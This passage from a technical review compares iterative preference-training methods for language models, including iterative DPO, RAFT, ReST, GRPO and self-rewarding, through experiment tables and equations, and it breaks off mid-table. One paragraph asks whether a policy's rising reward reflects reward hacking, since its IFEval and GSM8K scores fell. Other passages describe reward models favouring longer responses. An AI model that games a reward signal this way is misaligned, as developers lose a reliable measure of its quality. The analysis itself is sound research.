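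*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind of accumulation. It seeded a small Qwen model with traits such as misanthropy and ran repeated cycles of DPO. The traits grew stronger when each cycle used the previous cycle's model as both the starting point and the reference, but not when each cycle used the initial model for both. Because the starting point and the reference changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the growth.

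### Labels from a reward model

The best-known experiments with different label sources date from 2024. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are outdated, but the changes between rounds still show how the loop behaves.

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) wanted a recipe that developers outside the large companies could reproduce. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on public instructions and trained a reward model on public preference datasets to replace human labellers. Each of the three rounds used 20,000 new prompts. The policy generated several responses to each prompt (the paper gives both 8 and 16), half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, and the reward model picked the best and the worst.

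The SFT model remained the reference in every round, and beta was 0.1. Each round continued training from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time compared with restarting from the SFT model and did no visible harm. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the score on Arena-Hard (a set of difficult prompts for which a language model also judges the responses) and the accuracy on GSM8K.

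| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 10.2% | 5.6 | 74.2% |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4 | 79.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 29.1 | 80.7% |
| Iterative DPO, length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1 | 78.8% |
| Iterative DPO, UltraRM-13B as scorer | 20.7% | 24.3 | 78.9% |

Iterative DPO improved conversation much more than mathematics. The results also depended heavily on the reward model. With UltraRM-13B, an existing reward model, three rounds of fresh samples gave a lower AlpacaEval 2 win rate than offline DPO (last row). UltraRM-13B favoured long responses more strongly than the new reward model did, with an average correlation between length and reward of 0.19 compared with 0.06.

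Even the new reward model made responses longer. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character shortened the final policy's responses by about 42% and raised its length-adjusted win rate, but lowered its score on Arena-Hard, which doesn't adjust for length. Dong and colleagues could raise the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 44.8%, but performance on academic benchmarks then dropped significantly. They therefore chose their final model by having people read responses to random prompts.

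### Labels from an online AI judge

The ReST translation experiments suggested that a reward model's scores can become less reliable as the policy changes. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a large language model as the judge instead of a reward model. They also refreshed the data at every update, which amounts to iterative DPO with the shortest possible rounds.

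At each step, the current policy, a small PaLM 2 model, generated two responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.9. The much larger PaLM 2-L compared each pair in both orders, and the average of the two judgements determined which response was better. The policy then took one DPO step, with the SFT model as a fixed reference. The gradient did not account for the fact that the pair had been sampled from the policy.

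On TL;DR, where models summarise Reddit posts, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply at around 3,500 training steps. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps. Guo and colleagues then chose the best model from each run and had three people rate the responses.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
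| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The late collapse of offline DPO doesn't explain this gap, because the raters saw the best model from each run. But the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh responses, because the two runs also had different labellers. Offline DPO learned from human comparisons collected in advance, while online DPO learned from the judgements of PaLM 2-L.

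Developers can change a prompted judge's criteria without training a new reward model. When Guo and colleagues prompted PaLM 2-L to prefer shorter responses, the average length of the policy's responses fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and they were still better than the SFT model's.

Much of the gain may not require refreshing the data at every step. *BPO* (2024) keeps the policy close to the model that generated the current data. With only one additional collection of responses and the same total number of preference pairs, its win rate against human-written TL;DR summaries was 80.2%, compared with 72.0% for the offline method.

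### The policy as its own judge

PaLM 2-L was stronger than the model it judged. Yuan and colleagues asked whether a policy could score its own responses instead of relying on an outside judge. If training also made the policy a better judge, the labels could improve each round, which isn't possible with a fixed reward model.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of evaluating a response to produce the first model, M1. For each later round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts and the current policy wrote four responses to each. The policy then scored every response from 0 to 5, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Because these scores varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three for each response.

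M1 produced 3,964 preference pairs to train M2, and M2 produced 6,942 to train M3. When GPT-4 compared responses to 256 test prompts, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate, not adjusted for length, rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3.

Only the step from M2 to M3 repeats the loop, because M1 had not been trained with DPO. The policy also became a better judge during training, but it gained little in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

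Results from a longer series of rounds suggest that the judge's quality can come to limit improvement. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, controlling response length and using 5,000 prompts per round. It compared this with a version that also trained the model to judge, by having the model compare its own evaluations and running DPO on the resulting pairs.

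| Length-adjusted win rate | Self-rewarding | Judgements also trained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Ordinary self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points in the fourth round, while the version with a trained judge gained 4.0. Average response length hardly changed in either version, so longer responses don't explain the gains.

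### Labels from known answers

When the training problems have known answers, a program can label the responses by the same standard in every round. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, starting from Llama-2-70B-Chat. In each round, the policy wrote 30 solutions to every problem. The correct solutions also included the dataset's own, in case the policy had found none. Pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones, at 10 pairs per problem, gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

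Each round used the previous round's model as the reference and a beta of 0.1. The loss also included the likelihood term on the chosen response, divided by the response's length. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. Pang and colleagues had to raise the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in the last two rounds to find enough wrong solutions.

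Several single-round comparisons show where the gain came from.

| Training, one round | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO without the likelihood term | 61.8% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| The same, with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |

The likelihood term accounts for 11.3 points. Without it, the chosen solutions became less probable during training, the failure that the previous section describes. Training only on chosen solutions made the rejected ones more probable too, almost as probable as the chosen ones.

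The best evidence for repeating the loop is that a second round with pairs from the improved policy added 4.9 points, while doubling the first round's data added 1.7. The calculation for moving references can't explain this difference. A verifier always prefers the correct solution, and no finite difference in reward can represent a preference that never varies, so exact training would eliminate wrong answers to the training problems in the first round. Later rounds helped because real training had not eliminated them, and because the new pairs contained the mistakes the policy still made.

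The gains also shrank on two other datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 84.8%, 86.2% and 86.7% over three rounds. The number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, as more questions had no wrong responses to reject. On MATH, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 17.7%, 19.9% and 20.8% over three rounds, while one round of DPO without the likelihood term left it at 12.4%. Pang and colleagues used the same problems in every round and suggest this limits how much the policy can learn.

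### Labels from DPO's implicit reward

A DPO-trained policy can also score a response without writing an evaluation, because the log ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference model's is an implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) treats this reward and the prompted judge as two reward models inside the same policy, and compares them as sources of preference labels over three rounds of DPO.

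Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a loop called DICE on the implicit reward. Starting from a model that had already been through DPO, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored them with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the latest policy, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the reference from the round that produced it, and $|y|$ is the length of the response. The best and worst responses formed a pair, and $\pi_{t-1}$ became the next reference.

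With exact training, the first term would equal the original reward apart from a constant for each prompt. Another round would then add no information about which responses are better and would only push the policy further in the same direction, as lowering beta would. In practice, the implicit reward is an estimate, and the policy uses it to score responses outside its training data. On 500 pairs of generated responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choices 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data.

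The term $\alpha|y|$ corrects a strong preference for long responses. Without it, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to make the lengths as equal as possible, which reduced the average difference to 21 characters. They also mixed in pairs from *UltraFeedback*, the dataset used for the original DPO training, to limit the effect of errors in the implicit reward.

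The table compares the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of DICE, further training on *UltraFeedback* alone, and a policy that judged its own responses through a prompt. Before this training, Zephyr-7B scored 12.7% and the Llama-3-8B model 18.2%.

| | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UltraFeedback*, fixed reference | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
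| *UltraFeedback*, moving reference | 13.4% | 4.6% | 22.3% | 22.5% |
| Policy as prompted judge | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

The first two rows separate the effect of the reference model from that of the data. Updating the reference model while keeping the old pairs added at most about two points on Llama 3 and did not prevent the collapse on Zephyr. The prompted judge scored fresh responses, but only in whole numbers from 0 to 5, which may be too coarse to distinguish responses of similar quality.

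Much of DICE's advantage came from the correction for length. In the first round on Zephyr, training on only generated pairs without the length term gave a win rate of 13.3%, barely above the starting model's. Adding the length term raised it to 18.9%, and mixing in *UltraFeedback* pairs brought it to 19.0%. Chen, Liu and colleagues tuned beta on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which probably makes the reported win rates somewhat too high, although they did the same for the methods they compared with DICE.

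The 2024 version of *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* reports that a third round lowered the win rate, both for DICE and for the prompted judge. With the prompted judge, Llama 3's win rate fell from 21.8% to 16.9%. The paper suggests that using new prompts in each round might help, since the experiments reused the same ones.

### Improving the chosen responses in stages

Kim and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT and the response pairs in *UltraFeedback*, and replaced only the chosen responses. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 new responses, and a reward model picked the best among these and the original chosen response. After DPO on the improved pairs, the trained model wrote another 16 responses per prompt for a second stage, in which it also served as the reference model.

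Each model generated eight responses to each held-out prompt, and the model whose best response had the higher reward won that prompt. The first-stage model beat ordinary DPO on 52.7% of prompts. The second-stage model beat the first on 52.1% and ordinary DPO on 58.6%. To test whether the improved responses mattered, Kim and colleagues also trained models that updated the reference between stages but kept the original pairs. The models trained with improved responses beat those models on 52.4% of prompts after one stage and 54.1% after two.

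These are small gains, and the reward model that picked the training responses also decided the winners. Other benchmarks give a less favourable picture.

| | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 64.0% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| First stage | 62.9% | 55.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Second stage | 61.6% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format. Kim and colleagues see no consistent evidence of reward hacking in these results. But the second stage raised the reward while the IFEval score fell by 7.5 points and the GSM8K score by 3.8, so the higher reward is weak evidence that the model improved overall.

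## Which method does better when they are run on the same task?

The experiments that introduced these methods used different models, prompts and scorers, so their results don't show which method is better. Even on the same task, the methods differ in several ways at once.

| | RAFT | ReST | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Current policy | Current policy, plus human-written pairs | Reference model or other models | Latest policy |
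| What is kept | Best response to each prompt | Everything above a rising threshold | Labelled pairs | Best and worst response to each prompt |
| Trains on bad responses? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New responses | Every round | After several Improve steps | Never | Every round |
| Training starts from | Previous round's policy | Previous step's policy | Fine-tuned model | Usually the previous round's policy |
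| In memory during training | Policy | Policy | Policy and reference model | Policy and reference model |

RAFT, ReST and iterative DPO also need a scorer, but developers can run it as a separate step before training.

### RAFT and iterative DPO on mathematics

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested most of these methods on about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Each iteration used 1,024 problems and, for RAFT and GRPO, four responses to each. Because a verifier scored the responses as right or wrong, RAFT kept every correct response instead of a single best one. The table gives accuracy averaged over three benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), with 16 attempts per problem. Reinforce is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that gives right responses a reward of 1 and wrong ones a reward of −1.

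| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

On the Qwen model, RAFT came within 0.2 points of PPO, although it has no critic and doesn't learn from wrong responses. Iterative DPO was 3.5 points behind RAFT overall, and nearly all of that gap came from Minerva Math, where it trailed by 9.6 points. It was 1.4 points behind on Math500 and 0.7 points ahead on OlympiadBench.

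### RAFT++: a fast start and a loss of entropy

RAFT makes several updates on each batch, so the policy has already changed by the time it reaches the later ones. RAFT++ corrects for this with importance weights. For each token of a correct response, it computes the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the batch was generated:

$$s_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

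It then maximises the average of $\min(s_t,\, 1+\epsilon)$ over those tokens. At the first update, every ratio $s_t$ is 1 and the gradient has the same direction as in supervised fine-tuning, apart from a correction for response length. Later, a token gets more weight as its probability rises, until its ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$ and it stops contributing to the gradient. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token that started at 10% stops contributing when its probability reaches 12%.

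When Xiong and colleagues used importance weights without the cap, the method did worse than ordinary RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that PPO's clipping rule rarely took effect and could be turned off. But Xiong and colleagues suggest that the rare cases matter because they involve ratios far from 1, which can produce very large updates.

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s entropy had dropped much faster than GRPO's on both models, so it was sampling fewer different lines of reasoning to learn from. To test whether this caused the slowdown, Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 on the LLaMA model. A higher limit mainly helps unlikely tokens, since a token that starts with a probability of 90% can never reach either limit. Entropy became more stable,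 and RAFT++ did better late in training.

GRPO's final lead over RAFT++ was only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on LLaMA. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a larger lead in *AsyncWebRL*, where they trained agents to carry out tasks on websites from screenshots. The success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on unfamiliar websites rose from 26.2% to 39.3% with RAFT++ and to 45.4% with GRPO. They argue that on harder tasks, where successes are rare, copying those successes can't suppress the most common failures, whereas GRPO penalises those failures directly.

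The GRPO run also normalised its loss differently, but this shortened the agents' attempts without affecting how many succeeded. The training system probably mattered more. Both runs kept training while older copies of the policy were still generating attempts. An earlier system that also learned only from successes, but without this delay, reached 42.9%. Learning from failures may therefore account for less than half of GRPO's six-point lead.

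### Problems with only wrong responses

GRPO also beat Reinforce, although both learn from wrong responses. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues removed parts of Reinforce's training data on the LLaMA model. Removing problems whose four responses were all wrong improved training reward the most. On these problems, Reinforce lowers the probability of every response without a right one to learn from. Removing problems with only right responses helped little.

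GRPO learns nothing from problems where the responses are all correct or all wrong, because every response gets the same score. Reinforce-Rej leaves out these problems but otherwise works like Reinforce, and it matched GRPO on both models. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, improved performance very little.

Ignoring problems with only wrong responses is probably only part of the reason for GRPO's advantage over Reinforce. Subtracting the average reward cancels the update on these problems, but adding this step to Reinforce didn't improve the reward and moved the policy further from its starting point. The subtraction also changes the weights on other problems. With one right response in four, the right one gets +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5, instead of +1 and −1. This change may have cancelled the benefit of ignoring the problems with only wrong responses, but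 GRPO uses the same subtraction and did well.

### How often DPO needs new responses

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss and varied how often they refreshed the model that generated the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a verifier scoring the responses, and separately on ordinary requests from ChatGPT users, with a reward model scoring them. The table shows Math500 results for the mathematics models, and length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates and Arena-Hard scores for the chat models.

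| | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Refreshing the responses raised offline DPO's accuracy on mathematics by 3.5 to 5.2 points. The refreshed versions and GRPO scored too close together to rank, since the standard errors are above one point. A developer could therefore refresh the responses only once every 100 updates with no visible loss of accuracy.

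The gaps were larger on chat, at 5 to 12 points on Arena-Hard and 25 to 30 on AlpacaEval 2. Repeated prompts may explain some of this. The chat models trained on only 1,000 prompts, compared with 261,440 problems in the mathematics set, and 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each meant about 48 passes through them. Offline DPO saw the same pairs on every pass, while the refreshed versions got new responses to the old prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each chat run, which limits the damage from repetition. On chat, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use.

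Response length changed in opposite directions on the two tasks. On mathematics, online DPO could collapse into very short responses if the reference model stayed fixed, and accuracy then fell. Early in training, the model's short answers were right more often than its long ones, so the preference pairs favoured short answers. When the reference model was updated along with the generator, training remained stable and responses gradually became longer. This stability is somewhat surprising because, in theory, updating the reference model constrains the policy less.

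The chat models were trained with a fixed reference model. Their responses tended to get longer during training because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by choosing checkpoints with a length-adjusted reward.

Entropy fell sharply on mathematics in all the refreshed DPO runs and in GRPO. Both methods train on wrong responses, so negative examples alone don't prevent the fall. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but entropy was measured on the generated responses, which in that run didn't come from the trained policy, so the measurement could have missed one. Entropy fell less on chat. Adding a bonus for high entropy didn't reliably keep entropy stable on mathematics.

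The gains hardly carried over between tasks. Online DPO on chat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. A single model trained on both tasks scored 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, keeping nearly all of the mathematics gain.

### Why DPO's rank changes between studies

Iterative DPO finished 7.5 points behind GRPO in experiments by Xiong and colleagues, but online DPO finished 0.6 points ahead of GRPO on Math500 in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general assistant that had already been through preference training.

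Another possible reason is that iterative DPO generates new responses less often. But Lanchantin and colleagues saw no drop in performance even when they went 100 updates between refreshes, so this could explain the difference only at much longer intervals than they tested.

Tuning may matter more, since a less carefully tuned DPO run could easily lose several points. Xiong and colleagues tuned all their methods but took iterative DPO from a separate codebase. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly. To make it more stable, they had to change a setting of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. On mathematics, they also had to update the reference model. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that DPO's loss function is worse than GRPO's when the responses are fresh.

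### Fresh responses or a different loss?

There is a mathematical reason for the similar results of online DPO and GRPO. If the reference model is updated at every step, as in the online mathematics runs, every pair has a weight of 0.5 and the DPO gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

If GRPO samples one right response, scored 1, and one wrong response, scored 0, it gives them advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Its update then has the same direction as DPO's, apart from GRPO's small KL penalty.

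Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every right response with every wrong one, combining the DPO and GRPO losses, and adding the likelihood term that had helped Pang and colleagues so much. None of these changes to the loss made a substantial difference. The likelihood term was probably unnecessary because the chosen responses hardly lost probability in these runs.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) also kept the DPO loss and changed only the freshness of the data, using models that predict protein structures. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely a predicted shape matches the true one. On one test protein, online and offline DPO did about equally well with 100 scored samples. With 1,000 samples, online DPO reached 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. More samples from the original model helped little once the range of its outputs had become the limit.

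Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs each. On GSM8K, none was significantly better than the original, and one was significantly worse. This doesn't show that the loss is unimportant, because even the best version's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed smaller improvements. The version that did worst on this model was the best of the methods tested on a 7-billion-parameter model.

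Li also reports that a form of GRPO beat offline DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K, and attributes the gap to online training. GRPO differs from DPO in its loss as well as in its use of fresh responses, though, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. But the two models scored within 0.1 points of each other on MATH, whose problems weren't used for training. Li suggests that the methods differed mainly in how well they taught the answer format that GSM8K's scoring requires.

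The freshness of the data explains less of the result in a comparison between GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on sets of up to 100 problems about filtering and transforming lists of integers. Fine-tuning used 192 responses per problem from the starting model. GRPO generated responses from the current policy, refreshed 300 times. On the sets of easy and mixed problems, each method used 19,200 responses in total.

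| Accuracy on test problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed problems | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Problems the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so fine-tuning hardly improved it. Poorly chosen settings are an unlikely cause, because Chaudhry tried nine configurations of fine-tuning for each problem set and only one of GRPO.

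Three rounds of fine-tuning with fresh responses raised accuracy from 66.9% (the last row) to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. This gain is uncertain because the repeated version also trained for longer, and accuracy varied by up to 2.3 points when the same model was tested on another machine. The rest of the gap could come from wrong responses, refreshing the responses more often, a higher learning rate or, for these problems only, more samples.

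This gap is much larger than the one between RAFT++ and GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' study. Their version of fine-tuning drew new responses at every iteration, from a pool of 860,000 problems instead of 100. Chaudhry also kept every correct response, with no limit per problem, so only 595 of the 7,961 training examples from the mixed set came from hard problems. GRPO made most of its gains on hard problems. Training on the mixed set with GRPO raised accuracy on them from 29.0% to 58.0%, while no fine-tuned model exceeded 29.7%. Capping the number of responses per problem, as Singh and colleagues did in ReST-EM, might have narrowed the gap.

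In one case, fine-tuning on stored responses lowered a model's accuracy. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) started with an instruction-tuned model that already solved 94.0% of GSM8K problems. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and an offline version of GRPO both reduced this to about 87–88%. Accuracy was 93.7% after online GRPO and 94.2% after DPO. DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller and far fewer examples, so it may have preserved accuracy by changing the model less.

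### What negative examples add

A policy's probabilities must add up to one, so making its wrong responses less likely also makes its right ones more likely. With enough fresh samples, learning from either kind gives the same update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}[y \text{ right}]\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}[y \text{ wrong}]\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

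Negative examples matter in practice because training uses only a few responses per prompt and often makes several updates on each batch. If all four responses sampled for a problem are correct, for example, GRPO leaves the policy unchanged, while RAFT++ makes those four more likely and other correct responses less likely.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculate that rewarding a token, which raises its score, reduces the entropy $H$ at that position when the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$. With three possible tokens at 70%, 20% and 10%, the threshold is about 45%, so rewarding the first token makes the policy less varied and rewarding either of the others makes it more varied. Since the policy mostly draws likely tokens, a method that rewards tokens but never penalizes them tends to strengthen what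 the policy already does.

Experiments agree on the direction of the effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy collapsed most severely when training left out all penalised tokens, and was high when it left out all rewarded ones. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that training only on right responses shortened a model's answers, while training only on wrong ones lengthened them.

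Studies disagree on whether training on wrong responses alone is enough. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B only on wrong responses. This raised pass@K at every K up to 256 and often matched PPO and GRPO. Training only on right responses raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered pass@K at larger K.

Tang and colleagues found that the effect of training on only right or only wrong responses depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on wrong responses alone gave about the same pass@32 as DAPO, which uses both kinds. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steady progress when training used only wrong responses, and the model eventually produced garbled text. When trained only on right responses, that model learned to guess answers without working them out. A distilled reasoning model got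 worse with either kind alone and improved only with both. Of the weightings they tried on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving right responses half as much weight as wrong ones produced the best validation results.

The garbled text shows a limit of negative examples. Penalizing a response lowers its probability but doesn't determine which other responses become more likely. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its method, which learns only from rejected responses. The method is meant for tasks where a verifier can show that an answer is wrong but can't confirm that it is right.

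The kind of wrong answer used in training also matters. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that plausible wrong answers had more influence than other wrong answers. Training on right answers alone didn't make the plausible wrong ones much less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies this idea by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with convincing reasoning. Iterative DPO can obtain such examples more easily, since its rejected responses are mistakes the current policy makes.

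*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that repeated fine-tuning on filtered responses performed about as well as GRPO on tasks including GSM8K. The fine-tuning used wrong responses as well as right ones, so the result doesn't show that RAFT's simpler selection would have done as well.

### Closing the gap without new responses

Iterative DPO usually trains a separate preference model to label its new responses, while offline DPO doesn't. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, asked how much of iterative DPO's advantage comes from the preference model. A preference model trained on the same labelled pairs as the policy can't add information about what people prefer, but it might extract the information in those pairs better than the policy does.

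Their method, DP3O, trains the preference model on the original pairs and then uses its estimates to train the policy on the same pairs. Let $\hat p$ be the preference model's estimate of how likely the chosen response is to win, and $p_\pi$ the probability implied by the policy's log ratios. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log p_\pi - (1-q)\log(1-p_\pi), \qquad q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

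With $\alpha = 1$, the new loss is the ordinary DPO loss. In the example about the sky, an accurate preference model gives A a 67% chance of beating D. The DPO loss keeps falling as $p_\pi$ approaches 100%, whereas with $\alpha = 0$ the new loss is lowest at 67%, so minimizing it doesn't widen the gap between the two responses beyond that point.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on conversations from HH-RLHF, using Pythia-2.8B. A larger reward model replaced the human labellers and also judged the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt. Each win rate is the average of the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. For the noisy versions, they flipped some of the original labels at random.

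| Average win rate | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half of the gap without generating any new responses, and it took 42% less time than iterative DPO. It was 4.7 points behind iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call their performance comparable. The remaining difference could come from fresh responses or from choosing the best and worst of eight. With noisy labels, DP3O did better than iterative DPO, which trains on the preference model's choices as if they were certain.

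In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the separate preference model was better than DPO's implicit reward at picking the best and worst of several responses. It also couldn't memorise randomly flipped labels, while the implicit reward, built on the same network, could. In earlier work on DICE by Chen, Liu and colleagues, however, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than a separate reward model did. Zhang and colleagues' test may favour the separate model, because the simulated labeller was also a reward model that followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

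DP3O's gains over DPO were smaller on larger models. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies compares ReST's rising thresholds with iterative DPO on the same task. The closest comparison is in the ReST-MCTS\* paper, which tested ReST-EM against Self-Rewarding, but ReST-EM applies only one filter. ReST's main advantage is that it reuses each batch, so a useful comparison would give both methods the same number of generated responses and measure the total computing time.

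The direct comparisons of RAFT with iterative DPO and GRPO also come mainly from mathematics, where a verifier gives every correct response the same score, so RAFT cannot rank them. Lanchantin and colleagues tested DPO and GRPO on chat, where RAFT's selection of a single best response would matter more, but they did not test RAFT.

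## Where do many rounds of selection lead?

Most of the ReST and iterative DPO experiments stopped after two to four rounds, and the gains usually shrank with each round. A loop with perfect selection and training would improve the model much further. Comparing the experiments with that ideal helps show what limits real loops.

### Repeating best-of-N

Suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same score, and that training copies the distribution of the selected responses exactly. Let $F(y)$ again be the probability that a sample from the starting policy scores no higher than $y$. The best of N samples scores no higher than $y$ only if all N do, which has probability $F(y)^N$. That becomes the new policy's own distribution, and the next round raises it to the power N again. After $T$ rounds,

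$$F_T(y) = F(y)^{N^T}$$

Running $T$ rounds of best-of-$N$ is equivalent to a single round of best-of-$N^T$. Three rounds of best-of-8 equal best-of-512, but take only 24 samples per prompt. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $T \log N - (N^T-1)/N^T$. This bound is close to exact for long responses, because each one is very improbable.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent N | Win rate against the starting policy | KL divergence from the starting policy |
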